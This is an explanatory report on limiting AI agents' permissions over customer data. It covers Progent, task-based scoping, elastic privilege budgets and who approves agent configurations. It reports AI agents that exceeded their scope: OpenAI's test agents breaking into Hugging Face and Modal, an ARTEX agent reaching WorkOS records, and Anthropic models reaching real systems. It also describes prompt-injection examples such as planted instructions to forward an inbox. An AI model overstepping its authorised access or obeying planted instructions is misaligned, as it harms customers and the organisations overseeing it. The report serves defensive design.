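The labels halved the share of scenarios in which this model moved to a powerful tool too early, but they barely changed how often it completed the task without one. It usually tried the three ordinary tools first, got an error from each, and then used the powerful tool. Retrying any of the ordinary tools would have worked. The instruction to retry probably explains much of the difference between the two conditions.

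To check whether the labels' content mattered, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues also ran a version in which each label gave the tool's response time. These labels didn't reduce early use of powerful tools by any model. The privilege labels kept most of their effect on two small models when 30% of their values were random, so a company could use imperfect labels, but it would need to keep them where an attacker can't edit them.

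Even with both labels and instruction, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool at least once in 39.3% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely did, but without the labels or instruction it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Stopping is a good way to fail when an agent works near customer data, because a person can fix the connection and restart the agent. Companies should not count on every model to stop, but an agent can't use the powerful tools if its account lacks the rights to them.

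### Permissions for a role or for a task

Companies usually set people's access by job, because resetting it for every task would take too long. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can read it and choose the permissions before the agent starts. Noyan (2026) compared the two approaches in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, using 600 tasks from an invented company with six departments.

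Noyan defined 15 permissions, such as reading the database or emailing outsiders, and gave each a weight from one to three according to its risk. An agent with all of them scored 31 points of exposure. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 tasks to predict the permissions each one needed, then tested it on another 100. Limiting permissions by department alone removed 27.9% of the exposure. Adding the model's predictions raised this to 84.4%.

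The difference matters for proposals to assign access by team. The invented company's security department could hold permissions worth 26 of the 31 points, as many as engineering and more than any other department. A security employee who only had to read one log would still have started an agent with nearly full access. Real departments may differ, but any list of permissions that covers everything a team might do will exceed what most of its tasks need.

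The exposure figure makes strict systems look better than they are, though, because it also counts the removal of permissions that the agent needed. A system that granted nothing would score 100%. Together, the department limits and the model withheld at least one required permission in 23 of the 100 test tasks. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should do this in fewer than 10% of tasks, and that about nine in ten of the permissions it granted should be necessary. No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, withheld a required permission in only 11% of tasks at its main setting, but it also granted more unnecessary permissions.

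An employee whose agent stops on nearly one task in four will soon look for a way around the system. The company could first run the predictions without enforcing them and compare them with the permissions agents use. It could then enforce them only for tasks where they prove accurate, and let employees request missing permissions for other tasks. It doesn't need predictions for recurring work such as invoice complaints, because someone can write the permissions once.

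Noyan's results also show the value of finer permissions. A quarter of all unnecessary grants were for permission to read the database, and the same permission covered one customer's invoice and the entire customer table. Noyan suggests splitting it by the sensitivity of the data. A row filter limits access further, so that an unnecessary grant exposes 40 records instead of 200,000.

The predictions depend on the task description, so an attacker who can add text to it may get the model to grant the permissions they want. A company that handles complaints this way should have an employee write the description or use a fixed form, and keep the customer's own message out of it.

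Yan found that having users write the rules themselves instead made things worse for people outside the software industry. The share of unwanted actions blocked was about 20 percentage points lower in the group that set its own rules than in the group that approved every action, with a plausible range of 8 to 32 points. The comparison was not fully randomized, because some participants joined the rule-writing group later. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but didn't reliably save time once the time spent writing them was included.

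Most of those rules were only "ask" rules. The few "never" rules blocked all 31 unwanted actions they covered. Administrators might write firmer rules than Yan's participants, who had no training in writing them, but the study didn't test administrators. If a company already knows it would refuse an action, such as exporting the customer table, it should write a "never" rule.

Even a strict rule can fail to block some tools if it refers to a broad category. Yan tested a language model that sorted tools into categories, so that one rule could cover every tool that deletes something. In simulations of "never" rules, this setup failed to block 14% of the tools in the forbidden category. Naming the permitted tools and blocking everything else avoids this problem, since nobody has to recognise every dangerous tool.

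### How Progent enforces a policy

Progent, a research system, takes that approach (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025). It sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool and can set conditions on the arguments. Progent checks the forbid rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. It then returns the reason to the agent, which can try something else.

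For the invoice complaint, a rule might allow the invoice tool only when the customer number is 4172 and the agent requests no more than 50 rows. If the agent requests data for customer 4173, Progent blocks the call regardless of the agent's reasoning. Progent checks the tool's name and arguments, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same result.

Writing such rules by hand for every task is impractical, so Progent uses a language model to draft them. The model receives the user's request and the list of tools, but no outside text that an attacker could have written. It can propose changes to the rules as the agent gathers more information, but this is riskier because that information may contain planted instructions.

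Progent therefore compares each proposed policy with the current one and applies the change automatically only if the new policy allows no tool call that the current one refuses. It searches for such a call with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. If the solver finds one, the change is an expansion and needs approval.

Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the instructions in an email from Alice. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent now needs tools for reading email and posting to Slack, and adding them to the policy requires approval. When the agent finds that the account name is "alice", Progent automatically narrows the Slack rule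 to allow posts only to that name. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt, and the agent then posts its summary.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two collections of prompt-injection attacks. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel and office tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. They report that the agent remained about as good at its ordinary tasks. The first policy alone reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%, so most of the protection there came from rules the model wrote before it saw any outside text.

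In these tests, Progent automatically approved every expansion to represent a careless user, so the results don't show how much protection a careful approver would add. Only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval, which suggests that a company could realistically have someone review them carefully. The tests covered attacks, so they provide little evidence about honest mistakes. Progent also assumes that the user's request is harmless, and it can't stop an agent from misusing a call that the task requires.

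Letting the agent run raw database commands would weaken the protection. A rule can easily check a customer number when the tool has a separate field for it. If the tool accepts any query as text, the rule has to detect every dangerous query from its wording, and there are many ways to write one. The company should give the agent specific tools where it can and use the database account's own limits for everything else.

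Policies also become outdated as tools and jobs change. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and people make mistakes when writing rules by hand. It also warns that hostile text in a tool's results could lead the system to relax its own rules. The solver's comparison appears to address that risk, as long as someone refuses the bad expansions. Automatic drafting reduces the work of writing rules but doesn't guarantee they are correct.

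Progent can combine the model's drafted rules with a fixed policy that applies to every task and takes priority over them. A company could limit this policy to a few rules, such as a ban on any tool that exports the customer table. These are easier to maintain than a separate set for each kind of task, and they still apply when the model drafts a poor policy.

### When the agent turns out to need more

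An agent may need more access as a task proceeds. For example, the invoice agent might discover that the customer's account shares an email address with someone else's, and that the invoice program confuses the two. It would then need the other person's invoices, which nobody could have known at the start. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends starting with minimal access and requesting more when necessary.

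An agent that requests access at each step may constantly interrupt people or steadily accumulate permissions. *Elastic Least Privilege*, a proposal by Parkinson and colleagues, is designed to avoid both. An agent starts with a small baseline of access and can obtain more without asking a person, but only within an outer limit set by its owner. Extra access expires, in their example after 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. It also uses up a budget that refills over time. When the budget runs out, the system withdraws all the extra access.

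A request uses more of the budget when the access is more powerful or the session has had more of Meta's three dangerous properties. Read access has a weight of 1, write access 3 and administrative access 9. The system multiplies the total weight by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the three properties that the session has had so far. The multiplier is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two. The system refuses any request that would add the third, however large the budget is.

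Parkinson and colleagues give the example of an agent that fixes a fault in a public code repository. It has already read text from strangers, so reading the code uses 1 × 1.5, or 1.5 units a minute. Write access would let it publish material, which adds a second property, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3, or 12 units a minute. If the agent has both for 20 minutes from the start, it uses 240 units. If it reads for six minutes to find the fault, then adds write access for another six, it uses 93 units, including a small addition for repeated requests. It also has write access for only six minutes instead of 20.

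In another example, planted text leads an agent to request one private repository after another. It gets access to eight, but the ninth request is denied because it would exceed the budget. The system also blocks the agent from publishing what it read, because publishing would complete the dangerous combination. The record that the session has contained private data remains even after the access expires.

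These figures come from a short simulation whose parameters Parkinson and colleagues chose to illustrate the idea. Nobody has yet shown that the full system works with real agents. In the later experiment with privilege labels, which tested one part of the system, agents did respond to visible costs, but often only by delaying their use of the powerful tool. The budget also doesn't protect against fast disclosure, since an agent can copy a repository in seconds. Where misuse can't be undone, Parkinson and colleagues recommend forbidding access or requiring approval for each use.

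The guarantees also fail if the agent can use a credential the system didn't issue, such as an administrator's password left in a project file.

To address neglected policies, the proposed system would record the extra access each agent requests. If an agent needed the same permission in most of its recent tasks, the system would suggest adding it to the baseline. It would also suggest removing unused permissions. The owner would still decide, because frequent use doesn't show that permanent access is safe. Companies could adopt this review without the proposal's prices and budgets.

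### Agents that work through a screen

Some agents work from screenshots, clicking and typing as a person would, instead of using separate tools to read an invoice or delete a customer. Their tool calls may contain only the position to click. A rule that checks a call's arguments can't distinguish "View invoice" from "Delete account", because the two buttons may appear at the same position on different pages.

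*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveys 21 research papers and open-source systems, along with five commercial agents for the web, desktop or browser. The commercial agents tended to offer AI-based safeguards as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and users couldn't always control those safeguards. Companies therefore often can't rely on these agents' own settings for precise limits.

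The application the agent opens can still enforce limits. If the company gives the agent its own login to the customer system, with permission to view but not edit, any click on "Delete account" fails. The login can also hide card numbers and show only the accounts assigned to the current complaint. The agent should use a separate browser profile, signed in to nothing else, because an employee's everyday profile may be logged in to the company's email and hosting accounts.

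Some older systems offer only one kind of login, which gives an agent access to every customer's records even when its task is narrow. The company could instead export the 40 relevant records for the agent to study and have an employee make any corrections. If the agent must use the live system, someone who knows it should approve each change.

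## Why security teams want broad access, and what has happened when they had it

The main reason for the proposal to reserve full permissions for security teams is that they can't know in advance where they will need to look. Someone searching for leaked passwords can't tell which of 400 repositories contains one, and an investigator tracing an intruder can't tell which systems the intruder entered. By contrast, an agent working on an invoice complaint needs 40 records, and the company knows whose they are before the agent starts.

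### The case for the exception

Attackers also use AI agents, which can work very quickly. ARTEX is a tool in which AI agents plan and carry out attack tests. Its author published it in July 2026 for authorised testing, and criminals and state-backed groups adopted it within weeks. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) describes a case, reported by Microsoft, in which an agent went from searching GitHub for leaked passwords to stealing data in five minutes. A defender who has to approve each search by hand could still be on the first few prompts by then.

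Defenders also have a lot to search. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, counted 28.65 million new passwords and keys in public GitHub code in 2025. About 64% of the valid ones it found in 2022 still worked four years later. Microsoft and GitGuardian advise companies to search public and internal repositories, the systems that build and release their software, and old versions of their code. A search that leaves out one repository may miss a database password stored there.

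Security staff also already have privileged access. They can often read logs from the whole company and disable other people's accounts, and they handle incidents. Giving their agents the same access does not let any additional person see customers' records. However, an agent will choose its own actions, and the company did not have agents in mind when it gave staff those rights.

### What each task needs

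The case for breadth is strong for reading and much weaker for everything else that full permissions include.

| Task | Wide reading | Writing or deletion | Real customer data |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Searching for leaked passwords | Yes, every repository and its history | No | No, though the agent may come across some |
| Looking for flaws in code | Yes, all the code | Only proposed fixes, for someone to review | No |
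| Tracing an intrusion | Yes, logs from many systems | Only to contain the intruder | Sometimes, to find out whose records the intruder read |
| Authorised attack testing | Only the systems under test | Yes, on those systems | Rarely, since invented records usually work as well |

An agent searching for passwords can work on copies of the repositories, in a container that can reach only the model. It often doesn't need to try the passwords on live systems to see if they still work, because Microsoft and GitGuardian advise companies to replace any password exposed in a public repository without waiting for signs of misuse. GitGuardian does suggest starting with the valid credentials that give the most access, and someone has to find out which those are. A short fixed program could make one harmless request with each password and report whether it worked, so the agent would never have to sign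 in anywhere.

Tracing an intrusion mostly requires reading data, but containing it requires changing systems. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had to revoke credentials and rebuild the affected machines. Because a theft can take only five minutes, a security team may want an agent to revoke a stolen key at 3 a.m. without asking. A company can allow that without allowing much else, since permission to revoke a key doesn't include permission to use it. If the agent revokes the wrong key, a service stops until someone issues a replacement. The outage could be expensive, but no customer's records are lost.

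The investigators may also need to know whose records the intruder opened, so that the company can tell those customers. If the database logs each request, a list of customer numbers may be enough. Otherwise, someone has to look at the tables themselves, and a read-only account will do.

Another reason to limit an investigating agent's permissions is that it reads text written by the attacker. The intruder's commands, file names and messages are all in the evidence, and any of them could contain instructions meant for an agent. With full permissions, the agent would have all three properties in Meta's rule when the company knows somebody hostile is in its systems.

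Attack testing is the strongest reason to grant write access, because a tester sometimes has to break something to prove that a flaw is real. The tester can usually do that on a copy of the system filled with invented customer data. For flaws that exist only in the live system's settings, the company can put a marked dummy record in the live database and ask the tester to retrieve it.

### Three exemptions that people confuse

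A security team that asks for an "unrestricted" agent may want any of three separate things: a model that refuses fewer security requests, bypass mode, or access to customer data. Refusals come from the model and its provider's filters, not from the permission mode or the credentials, so an agent in bypass mode may still refuse to analyse malware. A team can also keep every approval prompt switched on while using a model that will analyse anything.

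Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that in July the company wanted agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events left by an attack. It first tried leading commercial models, which required submitting large amounts of real attack code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on its own computers. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would normally have expected.

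Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue: "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." Delangue's business depends on open models, so he has a reason to draw that lesson. The company is more careful in its own disclosure, where it says the experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models and advises defenders to choose and vet, before an incident, a model they can run themselves.

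This analysis didn't require the other two exemptions. Hugging Face does not say which permission mode its agents used, but agents can read a copied log in any mode. They didn't need to delete anything or open customers' records to work out what the attacker had done. The log was sensitive because it referred to stolen credentials. Running the less restricted model in-house kept those credentials inside the company, so in this case using it was also better for privacy.

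A company can also choose to accept only the first exemption. Reclaim Security, a security software vendor, has joined Anthropic's programme for models with fewer refusals. Its chief executive says the model informs the company's analysis but "never runs the fix". The arrangement is sensible, though this is a vendor's description of its own product.

### Vetted access to less restricted models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now relax some safeguards for security professionals they have vetted, which partly solves Hugging Face's problem. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026.

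| Tier | Work it covers | Approved users |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attack testing and building tools for it | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 |

The requirements get stricter as the work gets more dangerous. For Red Team Access, an organisation must confirm that it controls outbound network connections, carries out background checks and uses only devices it controls. An in-house team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. If an organisation has too many users, all its workspaces lose access until it is back under the limit. Anthropic keeps data from most participants to look for misuse.

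Anthropic tells companies to "treat each grant like any other privileged access" and to keep each tier in its own workspace, role or cloud account. But the programme is also open to people outside security departments. Anthropic suggests Defense Access for developers and other employees who do security work, and on its Team plan the access covers every user, including those who do no security work. It also says that reviewing code, fixing known flaws and sorting security alerts don't require the programme. Many of the searches that security teams cite to justify special treatment may therefore work with the ordinary model.

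OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for advanced attack tests. According to OpenAI, even after approval, an administrator has to enable the feature for particular users or projects, and it must then be turned on for the request. In the Codex app, it is off by default. Participants may use it only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI also asks applicants for identification and details of their work, but says it doesn't expect these checks to prevent all misuse.

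Google has gone further by limiting who can use the model at all. According to its *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, the Cyber version has more permissive safeguards and is available only to trusted defenders. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services among those with priority.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes affect which requests the model will carry out. Neither programme turns off approval prompts or gives an agent a database password, so a company still has to decide whether to do either. Passing Anthropic's checks shows that a security team does real security work, but not that its agent should be able to read every customer's address.

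### WorkOS

The clearest recent case of security work reaching customer data happened at WorkOS, which sells login and user-management software to other businesses and had no part in the work. On 25 October 2026, an AI agent got into an internal tool that WorkOS's sales and support-facing staff use to look up customers. On 30 October, it retrieved records in bulk. WorkOS noticed later that day, after the retrieval had ended, when an employee saw unusually heavy use of a connected system.

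WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), published on 2 November, treated the incident as an attack and linked to reports of criminals and state-backed groups using similar tools. A security researcher then contacted the company and accepted responsibility. The researcher had been running benchmark tests with ARTEX, and the agent had gone outside its intended scope. An independent forensics firm compared the researcher's evidence with WorkOS's logs and confirmed that they matched.

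According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the agent could obtain data including business contacts' names, email addresses and phone numbers, account histories, and excerpts from sales calls and support discussions. A limited number of the support messages also contained email addresses of WorkOS customers' users. The company found no sign that the agent had reached its login services.

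The researcher says they deleted the data and shared it with nobody. The forensics firm confirmed who was responsible, but as Menow's *Un agent IA a accédé aux données de WorkOS* points out, the deletion rests on the researcher's assurance. The researcher is probably telling the truth, because they came forward voluntarily, but customers whose conversations were in the data still have to trust their word.

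WorkOS accepts much of the blame. The tool was open to the internet when it shouldn't have been, its login was weak, nothing limited bulk downloads, and monitoring missed the first access for five days. A criminal could have used those faults to take the same records. WorkOS has since started using ARTEX to test its own internet-facing systems, so it evidently still thinks attack testing by agents is worthwhile.

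This incident doesn't directly test the proposed exception, because it didn't involve a security team using broad access to its own company's data. But the researcher was a specialist with a legitimate purpose who had set up an isolated environment, and the agent still went beyond its target. The researcher made contact only after WorkOS had published its notice, and may not have known before then where the agent had been.

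### The AI laboratories' tests

The companies with the most expertise have had the same trouble. Business Standard's *OpenAI's AI agents compromised a customer at second tech firm Modal* reports that OpenAI's agents compromised a customer of Modal, a cloud company, during the same security test in which they broke into Hugging Face. By the autumn, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI researchers fired after sharing ‘sensitive’ safety data*.

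CX Today's *The AI Agent Security Risks CX Leaders Need to Address* reports that Anthropic has disclosed three incidents in which its models reached real systems during security evaluations. *The Next CX Security Risk May Be the AI Agent* (Willing, 2026) adds another incident, which Anthropic disclosed in September.

OpenAI's delay in noticing matters as much here as what its agents did. Mondaq's *OpenAI's Second Agent Incident Expands The Conversation* reports that the agents left the test around 9 July and broke into Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's staff found the evidence in their logs on the weekend of 18 July and told Hugging Face on 20 July. Although OpenAI had the agents' logs, Hugging Face detected the breach first and had already contained it without OpenAI's help.

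Supporters of the exception can reasonably reply that these incidents happened in attack tests, where people had told agents to find a way into something. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had also intentionally reduced some of the safeguards, as Kumari explains in *Decoded*. An agent that searches repositories for old passwords has a different instruction and no reason to break into anything. The incidents therefore provide very little evidence about how often such an agent would do harm.

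The reply works for password searches and log analysis, but not for the whole exception, because the exception is meant to cover attack testing and security teams ask for models with fewer refusals. A team that ran such a model in bypass mode on live customer data would recreate several features of these tests inside its own company. Its agent would also be closer to the data than OpenAI's agents were to Hugging Face.

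### What a security team's expertise changes

Skilled people can write a better task description, choose a safer environment and recognise trouble sooner, but they can't change how often the model misreads an instruction or mistakes a live table for a test table. In an unattended run, nobody is there to notice the trouble. Specialists also may not be more careful than other users. In the survey of developers, those doing safety-critical work more often approved actions without close review.

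A security team's credentials usually give access to more data than anyone else's. Suppose a support agent can open one store of 200,000 records and a security agent can open 20 such stores. If each agent makes a destructive mistake once in 10,000 tasks and destroys everything it can reach, the average loss per task is 20 records for the support agent and 400 for the security agent. The security team would have to be skilled enough to prevent 95% of its agent's destructive mistakes to bring the average loss down to 20 records.

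The numbers are invented, and assuming that every failure exposes all 20 stores overstates the risk from the security agent's own mistakes, which will usually affect only one. The assumption is more realistic for attacks, because someone who steals the agent's credentials or redirects it with planted text can reach all 20.

The other objection concerns monitoring. In many companies, the security team runs the systems that would detect an agent copying customer data. If that team's own agents are exempt from approval and the team also controls the logs, the people who would have to report a mistake are the ones who made it. Even honest staff can easily dismiss an alert about their own tool as expected activity, particularly when the tool's job is to do suspicious-looking things. Even a capable company can be slow to connect an intrusion elsewhere with its own test, as OpenAI was when it took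 ten days.

Security work by agents looks suspicious. Microsoft and GitGuardian advise companies to watch for a single source that signs in to several accounts in a short time, and a security agent testing a list of leaked passwords would produce that pattern. Either the company gets constant false alarms, or it exempts the security team's machines from the alert, which would then miss an intruder using one of them.

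### Conditions for a defensible exception

These problems suggest what a company should require before it lets a security agent work across customer-data repositories without approval prompts.

The scope should be written down and name the systems, the permitted actions and the data the agent may open. Network rules and account permissions have to enforce it, because an instruction in a prompt can't.

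Access should expire automatically when the task ends. Someone outside the team requesting it should approve it before the agent starts. Their job is to ask questions that a colleague under the same pressure may not, such as why a search for passwords needs permission to write to the orders table.

Each agent should have its own identity, recorded on a list that other staff can check. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* notes that many organisations list their uses of AI, but far fewer record which agents are running and which credentials they use. A company without those records can't tell which activity comes from its own agents.

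The agent's account should be read-only by default, with any write permission, such as the right to revoke keys, added separately. Another team should hold the logs and be able to stop the agent. Microsoft recommends decoys against attackers, and a decoy password would also be useful here. If the security team's agent is meant only to report passwords but signs in with the decoy, the other team finds out at once.

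Finally, the company should have practised recovery. After a destructive mistake, it needs to restore the database from a backup the agent can't reach. If data was disclosed, it needs to replace every credential the agent could have read and know whom to notify. Doing this for 20 stores at once will probably take longer than expected if the company has never tried it.

Companies have a precedent for much of this in emergency access, often called "break glass" access after old fire alarms. A hospital may let a doctor open the record of an unconscious patient they don't normally treat, and an IT department may keep a powerful account for when the usual login system fails. Practices vary, but organizations typically allow the access first and review it afterwards, because a delay could kill a patient or prolong an outage.

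| Condition | Typical emergency access for a person | What an agent needs |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Written scope | A reason recorded at the time of use | Systems, actions and data named beforehand |
| Expiry | Ends when the emergency does, often with a new password | Ends automatically at a set time |
| Second approver | Often waived, with a review afterwards | Required before the start |
| Separate identity | Sometimes a shared account kept for emergencies | A separate account for each agent |
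| Read-only by default | Often not, since the person may have to repair something | Yes, with each write permission added separately |
| Logs held by others | An alert on use and a later review | The same, plus the power to stop the agent |
| Tested recovery | Staff check that the emergency account works | Staff also practise undoing what the agent could do |

Reviewing access afterwards works tolerably well for a doctor, who opens one record and knows that a colleague will ask about it. An AI agent isn't deterred by the prospect of review, and it might open 50,000 records before anyone reads the alert, so most of the checking has to happen before it runs. Much routine security work isn't an emergency and doesn't justify emergency access. A weekly search for leaked passwords, for example, can have a fixed scope and a permanent account with narrow permissions.

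Limiting access is harder during an intrusion, because nobody can write a complete scope while an attacker is in the network. But the company can write most of it in advance. Suppose an alert arrives at 2 a.m. The engineer on call and a second person from another team approve a prepared set of permissions, under which an agent can read security logs from every system for eight hours and revoke keys on a list. It can't open customer tables. At 5 a.m. the agent finds that the intruder used an account with access to orders. The two people then approve one hour of read-only access to the column of customer numbers, so that the company knows whom to tell.

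Requiring a second approver might add ten minutes, a serious drawback when a theft can take five. This is why it makes sense to let the agent revoke keys on the prepared list as soon as the alert arrives, while its other actions wait for approval. Hugging Face made a related change after its incident, and a serious alert there now reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

Under these conditions, an agent could run in bypass mode inside its boundary and read more widely than any other agent in the company. It would not have full permissions, because its credentials and network access would be about as broad as the task. Security teams can make a good case for this level of access, but the tasks they cite don't support the wider exemption. The conditions also don't depend on the engineer belonging to the security department. A database administrator helping with the same intrusion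 would need the same access on the same terms.

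## Who sets and approves an agent's configuration

Terms like these protect customers only if someone checks each request against them and has the power to refuse it. Unless a company arranges otherwise, whoever starts an agent decides how it may act.

### Who decides in practice

The vendor makes the first decision by choosing the defaults. In 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for interactive sessions, and nobody at the companies using it had to agree to the change. Developers who had never opened the settings began working with an automated reviewer instead of approving actions themselves.

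The developer can then override the default with an option typed at launch or a line in a settings file. This takes seconds and needs no one else's approval, which may help explain why a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. An administrator can overrule both the vendor's default and the developer's choice through the organisation's managed settings, which users can't loosen.

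These choices determine the permission mode, but other people usually control the credentials and the network. Suppose a database administrator gives a developer a password that can change live orders, because the developer sometimes corrects them by hand. A network engineer allows the developer's computer to connect to a file-sharing site that a supplier uses. Months later, the developer starts an agent in bypass mode on that computer. Each person had a good reason, but together they have given an agent full permissions on customer data, and nobody has approved the combination. A single approval request should therefore cover the mode, credentials, network and data.

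### How administrators can enforce an exception

Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot let administrators turn off bypass mode. Anthropic publishes a sample Claude Code policy that turns it off, blocks the agent from reading two files, and ignores permission rules written by users or projects. Managed settings override every other level, except in a few cases where a user's stricter value applies.

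Administrators can control Codex centrally through managed defaults and requirements. A managed default sets how Codex starts. Users can change defaults during a session, but they can't override requirements. In OpenAI's example, the administrator lists the permitted approval policies and sandbox modes, leaving out full access and running without approval prompts. Administrators can also require the automated reviewer and forbid Codex from reading ".env" files. Their rules for particular commands can only forbid a command or require a prompt.

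In June 2026, GitHub added a similar control to Copilot, covering its command-line tool and the VS Code editor. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* describes it as the first governance feature in the company's centrally managed settings. All these centrally delivered settings have documented limits, so an administrator should check that a policy works on the machines and products that staff use.

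A company can also enforce different rules for different teams. In Codex, an administrator could set a default policy that excludes full access and a separate one that permits it for the incident-response group. Codex applies only the first group policy that matches a user, so the incident-response policy has to repeat every restriction the company wants to keep. If it lists only the permitted sandbox modes, the group could lose the requirement to use an automated reviewer. In Claude Code, Enterprise customers can configure each group centrally, and other companies can install a different settings file on one group's machines.

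So reserving bypass mode for security teams is technically feasible, but group membership applies whatever the members are doing. A security engineer allowed full access during an intrusion would also have it while editing a spreadsheet of customer contacts. Codex can vary the permitted sandbox modes by machine as well as by group, so a company could allow full access only on containers set aside for investigations. This is closer to what the security team needs, and it keeps the team's laptops under the ordinary rules.

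Anyone who can edit the policy can change what every agent under it is allowed to do. GitHub lets a company keep its Copilot policy as a file in a private code repository, so anyone who can change that file can lift the ban on bypass mode. The company should require a second person to approve changes to it. In Claude Code, several teams can keep their parts of the policy in separate files. Lists of denied actions combine, but if two files give different values for a single setting, the later file in alphabetical order takes effect. Another team's file could therefore override a restriction that the security team set with a single value, so the company needs to decide who may add files as well as who writes each one.

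### Six candidates for the decision

Six people or teams could plausibly approve a configuration. The platform team maintains the company's development tools and servers. The data owner is the named person who is accountable for a set of data and for who may use it.

| Candidate | What they know best | What they stand to gain or lose |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Developer running the agent | The task and the tools it needs | Finishes sooner, while customers bear most of the harm |
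| Platform team | What the settings enforce and what the network can reach | Fewer complaints if rules are loose, but more outages to repair |
| Security team | How attackers work and what has failed before | Takes the blame for breaches, and may want broad access for its own agents |
| Data owner | What the records are for and what losing them would do | Answers for the data, and gains little from another team's task |
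| Privacy officer | What the law and the company's promises allow | Deals with regulators, and gains little from faster work |
| Executive | The company's priorities and how much loss it can bear | Gains from faster work, and answers for a serious loss |

Agent makers let developers decide until an administrator intervenes, though few people argue outright that developers should decide alone. This is defensible when no customer data is involved, because the developer understands the task and can start at once. OpenAI has also warned that strict settings may push staff towards tools with less oversight. When customer data is involved, the developer gets most of the benefit of a loose setting, but other people bear most of the risk.

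Agent makers write their instructions on managed settings for administrators, who often work in the platform team. These administrators can check whether a promised restriction exists. A privacy officer might accept an assurance that the agent "only has access to test data", while a platform engineer can test this by trying to connect to the live database from the agent's container. But the engineer may not know that a table named "notes_2" contains customers' medical complaints.

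IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* says security teams must take charge of agents' identities and access. IBM sells software for this purpose, but its advice is sensible, since security staff are best placed to see that an agent reading outsiders' messages shouldn't also hold a powerful password. They are less able to judge whether a billing task needs customers' phone numbers, and they make some of the broadest requests themselves.

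Only the data owner can really answer the question of purpose. The head of support, for example, knows that customers describe illnesses and money troubles in support conversations, which matters if a marketing team asks for an agent to read them. But the data owner may understand little about agents, and could approve "read-only access" without realising that it lets an agent copy every record. The owner of the support data can't approve access to billing data, so a request that covers both needs approval from both owners.

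In Europe, it's safer for a company to seek its data protection officer's advice on an agent's access to customer records, record that advice, and have someone else approve the access. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, this officer advises the company and monitors its compliance. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the officer can't also hold a role that involves deciding why and how the company processes personal data. Approving an agent's access comes close to doing that, and the officer would later have to check their own decision.

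Executives can accept a risk on the company's behalf, and nobody else on the list has much authority to do so. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) argues that executives need to sponsor this work because it requires several teams to cooperate. They rarely know enough to judge a single configuration, so their time is better spent setting the general rule, settling disputes and deciding whether to accept a serious risk that the other controls can't reduce.

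None of the people who could approve an agent's configuration knows both what the data is for and what the settings do. It probably works best for the data owner to approve the data and its use, and for the platform team to confirm that the settings enforce what the owner agreed to. The security team should be able to object, and the privacy officer should advise on any new kind of use. When the security team makes the request, someone outside the team has to raise any objections.

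If every session needed two approvals, they would soon become a formality. A data owner who receives 40 requests a week is likely to approve them as carelessly as a developer approves prompts. The company can reduce the number of requests by approving a few standard profiles in advance. One might permit auto mode, a test database and a short list of network addresses. Any developer could use it without asking, and the owner would see only requests that go beyond it. If that cut the requests from 40 a week to two, the owner would have time to read them.

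### When the security team approves its own request

Separation of duties is the rule that whoever requests or uses a power should not be the only one who approves or checks its use. Banks apply it when one employee enters a large payment and another releases it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended something similar for machines in a 1975 paper on computer security. They argued that a mechanism requiring two keys is safer than one requiring a single key, because no single accident or breach of trust can open it.

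Using an agent involves at least five steps: requesting access, approving it, changing the settings, running the agent and checking the logs. In some companies the security team could do all five, because it writes the policy on agents, administers the security software and reads the alerts. Even when a colleague approves an engineer's request, both usually report to the same manager.

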